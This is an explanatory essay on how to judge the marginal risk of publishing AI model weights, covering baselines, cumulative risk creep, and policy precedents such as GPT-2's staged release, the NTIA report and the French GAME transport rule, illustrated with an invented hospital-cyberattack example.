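# Judging whether releasing an AI system makes the world more dangerous

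## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A company has trained an AI model and must decide whether to publish its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training that determine how the model responds. If the company publishes them, the result is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and change. Researchers and small firms could then build on work they could never have paid for themselves, but so could fraudsters and hackers. One way to judge the choice is to estimate how much harm would occur if the company published the weights and how much if it didn't. Specialists call this comparison counterfactual because only one of the two outcomes will happen.

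Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, faced this decision in 2026 with Inkling, a model that takes in text, images and audio. The company released the model's weights on July 15, according to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026). In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it explained that its decision depended mainly on whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. After testing, it concluded that this was unlikely.

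The test behind that reasoning is a subtraction:

**marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if the developer does not publish**

"Harm" is whatever damage the assessor has chosen to count, such as deaths or money lost to crime, over a stated period. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion loss counts as $10 million. The second term describes the future that would follow if the developer held back, including the attacks that criminals would carry out with other tools and the models that competitors would release. This future is the baseline, and the assessor's choice of baseline can change the answer a great deal. A positive result means that publishing makes the world more dangerous. The result is negative if the model helps defenders prevent more harm than it helps attackers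 cause.

The subtraction includes only harm, so a developer has to separately weigh benefits such as cheaper research or better software for a neglected language.

An invented company, Alder, has a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to break into hospital networks, 4% succeed with the tools now available, and each success costs $5 million. If Alder keeps the model's weights private, expected harm over the year is 1,000 × 0.04 × $5 million, or $200 million. If 5% of attempts would succeed once anyone could download the model, expected harm would be $250 million, and the marginal risk of publishing the weights would be $50 million. The one-percentage-point rise in the success rate is the model's uplift, which is how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they would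 otherwise use. Suppose also, for now, that no competitor publishes a similar model during the year, that hospitals do not use Alder's model to repair their own systems, and that nobody new turns to crime because attacks are easier.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total expected harm in a given situation, whoever causes it. In the example, it is $250 million if Alder publishes its weights and $200 million if it does not. A health ministry needs those totals to set its budget for hospital security. Alder's decision can change only the $50 million difference.

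"Marginal" here means "additional", as in "marginal cost", though readers often take it to mean "small". A marginal risk can be enormous if the release is what makes a disaster possible. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published a six-part framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models. A reader commenting on their article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil objected that victims would hardly agree that the risks were low, and pointed to a company that had lost $25 million to a faked video of its chief financial officer. The researchers replied that they meant risk compared with closed models and with older technology such as the internet, and that they were not calling the risk itself low.

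Comparisons of this kind predate AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites examples from nuclear energy and from European transport regulation, where one principle requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The paper also explains that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. That leaves little evidence for estimating their total probability, but a comparison can still be informative when the totals are uncertain.

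Part of the advantage comes from subtraction, because any harm that would be the same in both futures cancels out. Alder therefore does not need to estimate the damage done by gangs who would never use its model. Experiments also help. Alder cannot observe both futures, but it can have comparable groups attack the same practice network, let only one group use the model, and compare their success rates.

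The advantage has limits. Suppose Alder's experiment shows that success rises from 4% to 5%. That is an increase of a quarter whether criminals make 1,000 attempts a year or 3,000, but the marginal risk is $50 million with 1,000 attempts and $150 million with 3,000. An experiment on uplift can therefore establish the proportional increase without establishing the size of the harm, which a decision usually requires. Estimating the total for each future separately and then subtracting doesn't help either. If each total could be wrong by $100 million, a difference of $50 million between them means very little. Marginal risk is easier to estimate mainly where someone can measure the change directly.

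### From training to published weights

Publishing a model is the last of several steps that can each change the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access to a finished model, from fully closed to fully open source. The table below condenses those levels and adds two earlier steps, training the model and using it in-house.

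| Act | Who can use the model | What happens to the developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody outside the project | The developer can still alter, lock away or delete the model, unless someone steals it |
| Internal use | Staff, and the software they connect to the model | The developer can watch all use, but has to trust more people and systems |
| Hosted access | Customers, through an app or a programming interface (API) | The developer no longer chooses the tasks, but can filter, monitor, limit and cut off use |
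| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers who train the model further on their own data | The developer no longer decides alone how the model behaves, but keeps the weights and can revoke access |
| Published weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | The developer can no longer monitor use, enforce safeguards or withdraw the model |

Risk begins before the third row. A thief who copied the weights of an unreleased model could remove its safeguards and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a company. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centers might not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

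Hosted access means using a model through the developer's own servers, which gives the developer some control over its use, but not complete control. In the *Background* chapter of its 2024 report on open weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted that users can get around the safeguards of closed models too. Some use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get answers the model would normally refuse to give. Others fine-tune the model through the API. Thinking Machines, which sells fine-tuning on hosted weights, accepts that this allows worse misuse than plain hosted access, but considers it less risky than publishing the weights because the provider can still see what customers do and cut off their access.

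Developers lose the most control when they publish a model's weights. Users can then run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see them, and train away its refusals at a tiny fraction of the cost of building a model. A hosting site can take down its copy, but other copies remain, so nobody can recall the weights and a mistaken release is permanent. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

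The same model can therefore carry a much higher marginal risk as a download than as a hosted service. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made this distinction in a risk policy it posted on December 3, 2026. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that the policy assesses the two channels separately. It requires every model intended for open release to be tested without the protections that run on DeepSeek's servers, because the downloaded weights do not include them. The policy was gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day.

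### How the comparison entered AI policy

OpenAI made an early public attempt to reason in this way in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and declined to release it. The company feared that people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists fake news, impersonation and phishing among the possible abuses. OpenAI published a much smaller version instead and called the decision an experiment. It conceded that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model, but argued that holding back would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

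OpenAI then released larger versions in steps while outside researchers studied the models, an approach it called staged release. The version with 355 million parameters came out in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. OpenAI used counterfactual reasoning at almost every step. In May it justified releasing the next size up partly by saying that many others could already train something similar. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November it drew on a survey by Cornell University researchers, in which people rated the credibility of the models' text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the 774-million version 6.72, and OpenAI wrote that such a small increase made it more inclined to release the full model. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse.

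The survey result depends heavily on which earlier model the full GPT-2 is compared with. It scored 0.19 points higher than the August model and 0.84 points higher than the May model, which scored 6.07. A credibility score also doesn't measure harm directly, since it measures how convincing a passage is, not whether anyone would use it to deceive people or would succeed. Still, OpenAI had asked what one more release would add to what was already public, and Thinking Machines asked much the same about Inkling seven years later. Mira Murati, who leads Thinking Machines, was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

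The idea reached government through an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which called for a study of powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA gathered 332 public comments and published its findings in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. The report assessed marginal risks, which it defined strictly. To count, a risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines. It also had to come from future releases and go beyond the risks posed by models already in circulation.

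NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Its *Recommendations* chapter advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and keep the ability to act. Possible actions included restricting access if marginal risks came to substantially outweigh marginal benefits. NTIA argued that an early ban would cut off the research needed to find out whether restrictions were warranted.

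NTIA acknowledged a weakness in that advice. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release. The agency was also less hopeful about measurement than Williams and colleagues. Its chapter on risks and benefits describes quantifying marginal risk as "extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict perfectly what future models will be able to do. The two positions are compatible, because marginal risk can be easier to estimate than absolute risk and still be very hard to estimate. Comparing open models with the alternatives keeps rules from being stricter for one kind of system than for another that is equally dangerous, but NTIA warned that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe one.

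By 2026 the concept of marginal risk had become standard. Bengio and colleagues define it as the extent to which a release counterfactually increases the risk to society beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. They also caution that each step in a series of releases may look acceptable alone while the steps together substantially increase total risk. This caution applies to GPT-2's releases too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing every open-weight release with existing tools and proprietary models, but observes that most current evaluations still don't do this systematically. In the United States, NTIA had advised the government to watch and be ready to act, but Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the question of what to do about ever more capable open models had received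 "surprisingly little attention".

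## Specifying the decision, the alternatives and the harm

An assessor can judge whether a model is dangerous only after specifying what the developer intends to do with it, what the developer could realistically do instead, and how the model would lead to a particular harm. For example, a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital network may be useless to someone trying to grow a virus.

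An assessment should describe the release precisely, because "release" can mean anything from a trial with ten customers to publishing weights that can't be recalled. It should also describe the alternatives precisely, since a developer usually has more options than publishing a model or withholding it. Alder, the invented company whose model finds flaws in software, could publish its weights in six months instead of now. It could keep the weights and sell hosted access, or limit access to vetted users such as hospital security teams. It could also publish a weaker version, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in February 2019, or release nothing.

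Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.ai argue in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the decision is often which release channel to use rather than whether to release at all. They cite GLM-5.3, which Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. But an option counts as an alternative only if the developer could and would carry it out, so hosted access is not an alternative for a university group that can't pay for the servers.

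That leaves the route from the model to the harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe each route by its actor, its target and its vector, which is the sequence of events that turns a threat into damage. They then estimate the harm by multiplying four quantities:

**expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

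A model can raise any of the four. It might draw in new criminals, let existing ones attack more often, make each attempt more likely to work, or help them reach richer victims.

### The six parts of an assessment

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts its six-part framework from threat modeling, a standard exercise in computer security. An assessor applies the framework to one kind of misuse at a time. One of the paper's two worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find flaws in other software, and Alder's model does this well.

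The assessor first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In this case, the threat could have come from individual hackers, small groups or state-sponsored attackers.

The next consideration is the existing risk, meaning the risk without open models. Attackers already had an advantage, because they need only one usable flaw while defenders have to guard against all of them. They also had fuzzers, long-established tools that feed a program unexpected input until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing network security that can help automate the search for flaws.

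The third part covers existing defenses. Organizations layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, run the same detection tools on their own systems first, and pay outsiders who report flaws.

The assessor looks for evidence of marginal risk only after this. The researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether these relied on open models. When the researchers gave ChatGPT and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 the same piece of code containing a real flaw, both models found it. The developer of a closed model can in principle watch for abuse, but a request to find flaws in code looks much the same whether it comes from a security engineer or an attacker.

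The fifth part is to assess how easily people could defend against whatever risk the models add. Language models had already helped a widely used fuzzer test more code, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

Uncertainty and assumptions come last. The researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best detection tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense.

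They judged the marginal risk from the models of early 2024 to be low, a conclusion that relies heavily on the assumptions in the sixth part. Two years later, Anthropic decided against a public release of its Mythos model because of cybersecurity concerns, as Zhang (2026) recounts in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. An assessor who had written down the assumptions in 2024 would know which parts of the assessment to redo.

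Unlike in the first case, the researchers found that open models added considerable marginal risk in their other case, digitally altered sexual images of real people, and that there was no easy defense. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000. But users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, share the fine-tuned model with people who had no technical skill, and run it on a laptop or phone.

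Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework cannot settle a release decision alone. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, leaves out what people lose when a developer withholds a model, and cannot deal with kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

### What earlier studies left out

The researchers also used the framework to score seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse: targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. Six were incomplete. Most identified the threat clearly, but four offered no evidence of marginal risk and two offered only some.

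The gaps were often basic. The phishing study didn't examine whether messages written with open models would get past email services' filters. The disinformation study showed that models make text cheaper to produce, but it didn't include the cost of running fake accounts and avoiding moderators, which probably matters more. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered all six parts. It established how common computer-generated material was beforehand, with photorealistic examples making up less than 1% of the material found on the forums. It also traced most of the computer-generated material to one family of open models and examined the possible defenses and their weaknesses.

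A study with an incomplete score could not show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though it was not necessarily wrong. In the biological study, from October 2023, researchers at MIT reported that an open model could help people find information on pandemic pathogens, and they recommended against letting the weights of highly capable models spread. They had not checked what the same people could find online. RAND and OpenAI ran that comparison soon afterwards, and neither found that participants with a language model did significantly better than those with only the internet. In their newsletter, Kapoor and colleagues called the MIT study a cautionary tale, but they also warned that a low marginal risk might not stay low. The risk may have risen since then. In a trial published in March 2026, which Zhang summarizes, novices with several frontier models answered biosecurity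 questions about four times as accurately as novices with internet search alone.

Later studies have filled some of the gaps. Murray and colleagues estimated the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack, first without AI and then with it, and reported the uncertainty in their results. But their models cover only part of the framework. They assume that attackers have full use of a model's dangerous abilities, whether by getting around a closed model's safeguards or by altering an open one, so the results compare AI with no AI and do not isolate the effect of publishing weights. They also hold defenses constant. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones.

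### Who would use the model

AI developers often describe potential attackers vaguely. Zhang collected every description of an attacker using cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. The startup Magic gave an unusually specific description of a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months of time and $1 million for computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and the policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe any attackers.

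This makes results hard to compare. If one company tests its model with undergraduates and another with professional hackers, both may report an increase in ability, but Zhang notes that they are measuring it from different baselines. Zhang therefore proposes that developers describe an attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five levels, before they design a test. The table shows the two attacker profiles that Zhang works out.

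| Attribute | Lone extremist with graduate training in microbiology | Criminal group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Can run a model independently | Can build tools and workflows around a model |
| Knowledge of the field | Some specific expertise, enough to plan an approach | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organization | Works alone | Informal leadership |
| Equipment | Shared university laboratory | Rented infrastructure and commercial attack tools |
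| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to one week |

The microbiologist and the criminals would want different help from a model, even though someone might call both "moderately capable". The microbiologist already knows the science and would gain most from help with planning and logistics, so Zhang suggests testing that with participants who have real expertise. The criminals lack knowledge of their targets, so a test should measure whether the model helps them acquire it quickly. People could still disagree about which level applies. For example, the profile assigns the microbiologist the second level of AI skill, but Zhang describes the microbiologist as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the lowest level better.

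The evidence is thin, but estimates suggest that AI's effect on harm depends on the attacker and the target. Murray and colleagues estimated harm in nine scenarios, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. With the AI systems of autumn 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of them. It rose most for phishing by amateurs, because models could already write personalized emails and gather information about victims. Estimated harm from criminal groups' ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, rose for small companies but not for large ones. Estimated harm from espionage by top states fell, supposedly because the tools would get in experts' way. Each factor in that estimate dropped only a little, but the combined drop was large because the factors are multiplied together.

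That last result deserves little weight. Most of the estimates came from a language model playing five experts, and the researchers think the apparent declines partly reflect the model's tendency to give narrower ranges than those in the baseline. Nine human specialists assessed one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and estimated a much larger increase than the language model did. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

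A state may also gain a lot from AI but little from a particular release. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, expects that in the near term only highly capable states will be able to use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations, since they have the money, data and expertise. It expects most other groups to adapt commercial and open-source models. If so, publishing a strong model would help a criminal gang more than a state that can build its own.

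An assessor also can't consider each kind of attacker separately, because what a novice can do with open weights depends partly on what experts choose to share. Concordia AI and Z.ai point out that a professional team could strip the safeguards from a published model and post the altered copy for unskilled users to download.

### Alder's decision in numbers

All the numbers in this specification of Alder's case are invented. The act is publishing the full weights on January 1, and the assessment covers the following year. The attackers are criminal groups that can adapt a published model but couldn't train one. They look for flaws in hospitals' internet-facing software, break in, and encrypt whatever they can reach to extort a ransom. The harm is a shutdown, defined as a hospital losing its clinical systems for at least 24 hours.

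The earlier version of the example counted every break-in as a success, at rates of 4% with today's best open-weight model and 5% with Alder's. But many break-ins never stop a hospital from working. If one in ten causes a shutdown, the success rates fall to 0.4% and 0.5%. Without modern AI, the shutdown rate would be 0.1%. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year in each case.

| Best tool available to the attackers | Chance of breaking in | Chance that a break-in leads to a shutdown | Overall success rate | Expected shutdowns a year |
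|---|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Today's best open-weight model | 4% | 10% | 0.4% | 4 |
| Alder's model, once published | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 5 |

If shutdowns cause all the damage, each costs $50 million. The total is then still $200 million if Alder holds back and $250 million if it publishes.

Splitting the route into steps also shows where defenders could respond. Alder's model helps criminals only with breaking in. If its release prompted hospitals to improve their backups, so that 8% of break-ins led to a shutdown instead of 10%, the expected number of shutdowns would fall back to four.

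If Alder had described the harm only as "assisting cyberattacks", nobody could have filled in the table. Kapoor and colleagues noticed the same problem in debates about open models, where people often treat finding flaws and writing malicious software as a single cyber risk, although each needs its own analysis. But a precise assessment of hospital shutdowns doesn't cover stolen patient records or attacks on water companies, so Alder would need a separate estimate for each harm it considers serious.

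Another common mistake is to compare publication only with never releasing the model. Publishing on January 1 adds one expected shutdown over the year compared with never releasing it, but only half a shutdown compared with publishing on July 1, since criminals would then have the model for the second half of the year anyway. Under hosted access, the expected number of shutdowns would probably fall between four and five, depending on how many criminals got past Alder's safeguards. Alder would have to test those safeguards rather than assume they work.

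The benefits of publishing also depend on the alternative. Never releasing the model gives up everything that hospitals and researchers could have done with it, while hosted access might preserve most of that. Even if Alder shows that the benefits of publishing justify one extra shutdown, publishing could still be the wrong choice, because hosted access might deliver nearly the same benefits with less harm.

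All these comparisons assume that criminals would otherwise use today's best open-weight model. If the baseline were a world without modern AI, publishing Alder's model would add four shutdowns a year instead of one.

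## Choosing what to compare the system with

Alder could truthfully report that publishing its model adds either one or four shutdowns a year, depending on the baseline. If it reported "one extra shutdown" without naming the baseline, readers couldn't tell how much danger AI had already added.

Assessors cannot observe in advance what would happen if the developer withheld the system, so they usually compare the system with a baseline they can test now. The table lists six possible baselines. It adds figures for 2023 and for Alder's previous model to the example. Like the example's other figures, these are invented.

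| Baseline | Question for the assessor | Expected shutdowns a year under the baseline | Shutdowns Alder's model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | How much has AI added to the danger altogether? | 1 | 4 |
| The models of a fixed past date, here 2023 | How much has AI added since then? | 2 | 3 |
| Alder's previous model | What changed between Alder's two versions? | 3 | 2 |
| Today's best open-weight model | What could attackers do that they can't already do with a download? | 4 | 1 |
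| Today's best hosted model | Would publication free an ability that now sits behind safeguards? | 4 to 5, depending on the safeguards | 0 to 1 |
| The world as Alder expects it to develop | What would happen only because of this release? | 4.5, if a competitor publishes an equal model on July 1 | 0.5 |

### What speaks for and against each baseline

A baseline without modern AI stays the same when companies release new models, so assessors can compare results from different years. Murray and colleagues started their estimates of cyberattack losses from this baseline. But Alder can't bring back a world without modern AI by keeping its weights private. Hospitals will still suffer four shutdowns a year, rather than the one they would suffer in that world.

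People often treat a fixed past date as equivalent to a world without modern AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) gives 2023-level technology as an example of such a world, although OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is more exact. One of its thresholds concerns models that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological or chemical weapon when the team would "otherwise" have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains that "otherwise" could mean a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

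That wording holds only the attackers' AI tools at their 2023 level, which is a sensible way to use a past date. Suppose hospitals have connected many more machines to the internet since 2023. Shutdowns would have risen even without better AI, so an assessor who used the number of shutdowns in 2023 as the baseline would wrongly attribute the whole increase to the models. It is fairer to compare 2023's tools with today's tools, both used against today's hospitals.

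The developer's previous model is the easiest baseline to test, because the developer can run both models through the same exercises. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, which compared an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier one. This comparison is useful to engineers but can mislead others. Alder's previous model was weaker than the best open-weight model, so measuring against it doubles the apparent effect of publishing. And if Alder had only ever offered the previous model as a hosted service, a test of the two models' abilities would miss the effect of letting people download the new one.

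Today's best open-weight model is usually the most informative baseline for an immediate release decision, since attackers already have it and nobody can withdraw it. But "best" has to mean most useful to the attackers being considered. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the misuse risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced groups. A small gang may be using a much weaker model.

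Hosted models are harder to use as a baseline because their safeguards may block criminals. Suppose a competitor sells hosted access to a model that finds software flaws as well as Alder's does. A test of ability would show no difference between the two, but publishing Alder's model would add no risk only if criminals could use the hosted model as freely as a download. If the hosted model's safeguards stop all of them, they are still working with the best open-weight model, and publishing adds a full shutdown a year.

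A forecast is the only baseline that fits the definition of marginal risk. If a competitor will publish an equally capable model on July 1, Alder's release adds only half a shutdown, the same as if Alder would otherwise publish its own model on that date. But nobody can check the forecast before the decision, and the sooner a developer expects its competitors to publish, the more harmless its own release looks. Two developers who each expected the other to publish could both calculate that they were adding almost nothing. Alder should therefore report a forecast only alongside a baseline that somebody can test today.

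### How small increases add up

Alaga and Chen distinguish "pre-AI" baselines from "post-AI" ones, which include the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which kind they used. They also warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could allow a series of releases that each look safe enough to raise the total risk to an unacceptable level.

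Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises expected harm by no more than 10% over the best model already available. Ten developers publish one after another, and each uses the full allowance. The risk grows by a factor of 1.1 each time:

**1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6**

Hospitals would go from four shutdowns a year to more than ten, and the yearly damage would rise from $200 million to about $519 million. The first release would add 0.4 shutdowns a year and the last would add 0.9, because each 10% increase applies to a larger total. If the regulator had instead capped the total at twice its starting level, the eighth release would have exceeded the cap.

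A single developer could also take advantage of the 10% rule. Alder's model raises expected hospital shutdowns from four to five, an increase of 25%, so it would fail. But Alder could release two weaker versions first, so that each of the three releases raised expected shutdowns by a little under 8%. All three would pass, and hospitals would still end up with five expected shutdowns.

Ten releases may not take long. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) describes how Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba released new open-weight systems within weeks of one another around the Lunar New Year. This shows how quickly a baseline can move, though not that each release raised the risk by 10%, or at all.

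Risks from separate sources can also add up. *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post attacking the concept of marginal risk, describes a biology laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If there were ten such laboratories, each could truthfully claim to add only about one percentage point, but the chance of a pandemic in any given month would be nearly 10%.

The hospital calculation assumes that defenders do nothing. If hospitals cut the risk by 10% after every release, they would slightly more than offset each increase, and shutdowns would fall from four a year to about 3.6 after ten releases. An assessor who compared each model only with its predecessor would record the same 10% increases either way, and couldn't tell whether hospitals were becoming safer or much less safe.

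The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this kind of gradual growth "risk creep". The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report contrasts static historical standards, which a developer sets at a particular date and never adjusts, with marginal risk assessments, which measure what a model adds to what is already possible. It warns that marginal assessments allow risk creep, and that an irresponsible company could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

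The Forum's members used different baselines. Anthropic made its initial assessments against a fixed 2023 baseline. Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, including open-weight models, and Meta looked for outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools or other frontier models. Amazon's baseline was other "publicly available research or existing tools", which Williams and colleagues note might include other models. Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions about whether the added risk mattered. The Forum called the choice of baseline an open question and did not recommend either approach.

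### The case against a fixed baseline

A second hypothetical company, Birch, has a model exactly as useful to criminals as today's best open-weight model. Compared with no modern AI, the model adds three hospital shutdowns a year, so a rule that allowed only two added shutdowns would stop Birch from publishing it. But hospitals would suffer four shutdowns a year whether or not Birch published, because criminals already have an equally useful tool. The rule would deprive researchers and small firms of a useful model without making hospitals safer.

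The problem gets worse as the baseline ages. Once the best open-weight model exceeds the baseline by more than the rule allows, the rule blocks every model that matches it, even those whose release would change nothing. An assessor who considers only the old baseline can't distinguish Birch's model from one that introduces a new danger.

The Frontier Model Forum also argues that a static standard could handicap a developer whose competitors accept weaker safeguards, and that developers might be unable to maintain one without industry-wide rules. This is partly a concern about market position, in which the Forum's members have an interest, but Anthropic argues that safety also suffers if careful developers fall behind and can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The Forum also objects, correctly, that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI, but an assessor can deal with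 this by holding only the AI tools fixed, as in Anthropic's footnote.

Given these objections, a fixed baseline is a poor test of whether a particular release should go ahead, though it is just as useful for measuring how far the danger has grown. In a report on the risks that Chinese AI poses to the United States, Remler makes the related argument that a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself is a threat whether or not an American system is better. Remler thinks policymakers who focus mainly on rankings become complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

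### A safety rule from European transport

Williams and colleagues cite a European transport principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. It is called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". French law applies a version called GAME to metros, trams and similar systems. STRMTG, the agency that oversees the safety of these systems, explains the requirements in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022).

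The French rule is much stricter than "no worse than what's already out there". When designers justify a new system by comparison, the reference system must have operated for at least two years with a good safety record. It must also do a comparable job under comparable conditions, so designers normally compare metros with metros and trams with trams. They also have to account for improvements in good practice since the reference was built. If the reference system is unsafe, matching it isn't enough.

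The guide also limits which gains designers can count. They can't claim credit for drawing people away from road travel, because the agency thinks allowing this would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. They also can't offset a higher risk of a derailment or collision with fewer accidents involving single pedestrians. If there is no suitable reference, as with an innovation, they have to analyze the risks directly.

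Today's best open-weight model would probably fail as a reference for Alder, because it may have been available for only a few weeks and criminals are already using it to shut down hospitals. A model with a two-year record would be considerably weaker, so following the French rule would push Alder towards using a fixed past date as its baseline. The standard for a new tram also rises as good practice improves, whereas a developer that compares its model with the most dangerous one available faces a looser standard after each dangerous release.

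The rule has two gaps that matter for AI. It deals with accidents, and the guide excludes public security problems such as suspicious packages and vandalism, so it offers little guidance on deliberate harm. It also limits the danger from each system rather than the total. Nuclear regulation can have the same gap. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), British regulators consider it unacceptable for a nuclear plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000. Ten plants could each stay below that level while their combined risk exceeds it.

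The transport rule works better for an AI system that replaces an existing process. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose comparing such a system with the process it would replace, because the correct answers needed to measure its errors directly are often unavailable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies this approach to evaluating tenders (bids for contracts). Across 200 synthetic cases, a person working with an AI system had an inconsistency rate 0.2% lower than two people did. This is modest evidence that the new process is no worse, because the difference is tiny and evaluators can consistently agree on a wrong answer. But the comparison at least covers the whole change, since the old process stops when the new one starts, whereas people can keep using older AI models they have downloaded after a new one is released.

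The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has adopted something like the French requirement for a safe reference. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can avoid an independent evaluation by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already met the code's requirements. Developers usually have enough information to do this only for their own models. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic training its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them. Under this test, a developer can't justify a release merely by pointing to a competitor's unsafe model.

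### Reporting two baselines together

Alder can use both a fixed baseline and a moving one. It can report that its model adds four shutdowns a year compared with no modern AI, and one compared with today's best open-weight model. The difference of three shutdowns is the harm that criminals can already do with existing models. Alder can't prevent that harm by keeping its weights private, but hospitals can reduce it with better defenses.

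Reporting both figures also distinguishes models that would look the same if compared only with having no modern AI. Birch's model adds three shutdowns by that comparison but none compared with the best open-weight model, so withholding it would prevent none of them. If another model added three compared with either baseline, it would be the first to give criminals any help, and withholding it could prevent all three.

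The two figures can show whether risk is accumulating over a series of releases. The table uses the earlier example of ten developers who each added 10%, and assumes that defenders do nothing.

| Release | Expected shutdowns a year afterwards | Increase over the best model already available | Shutdowns added compared with no modern AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.4 | 10% | 3.4 |
| Fifth | 6.4 | 10% | 5.4 |
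| Tenth | 10.4 | 10% | 9.4 |

The last column shows that the limit on individual releases is failing to control the total, but a regulator who saw only the third column would have no reason to worry. If hospitals were keeping up, the figures in the last column would stay level or fall.

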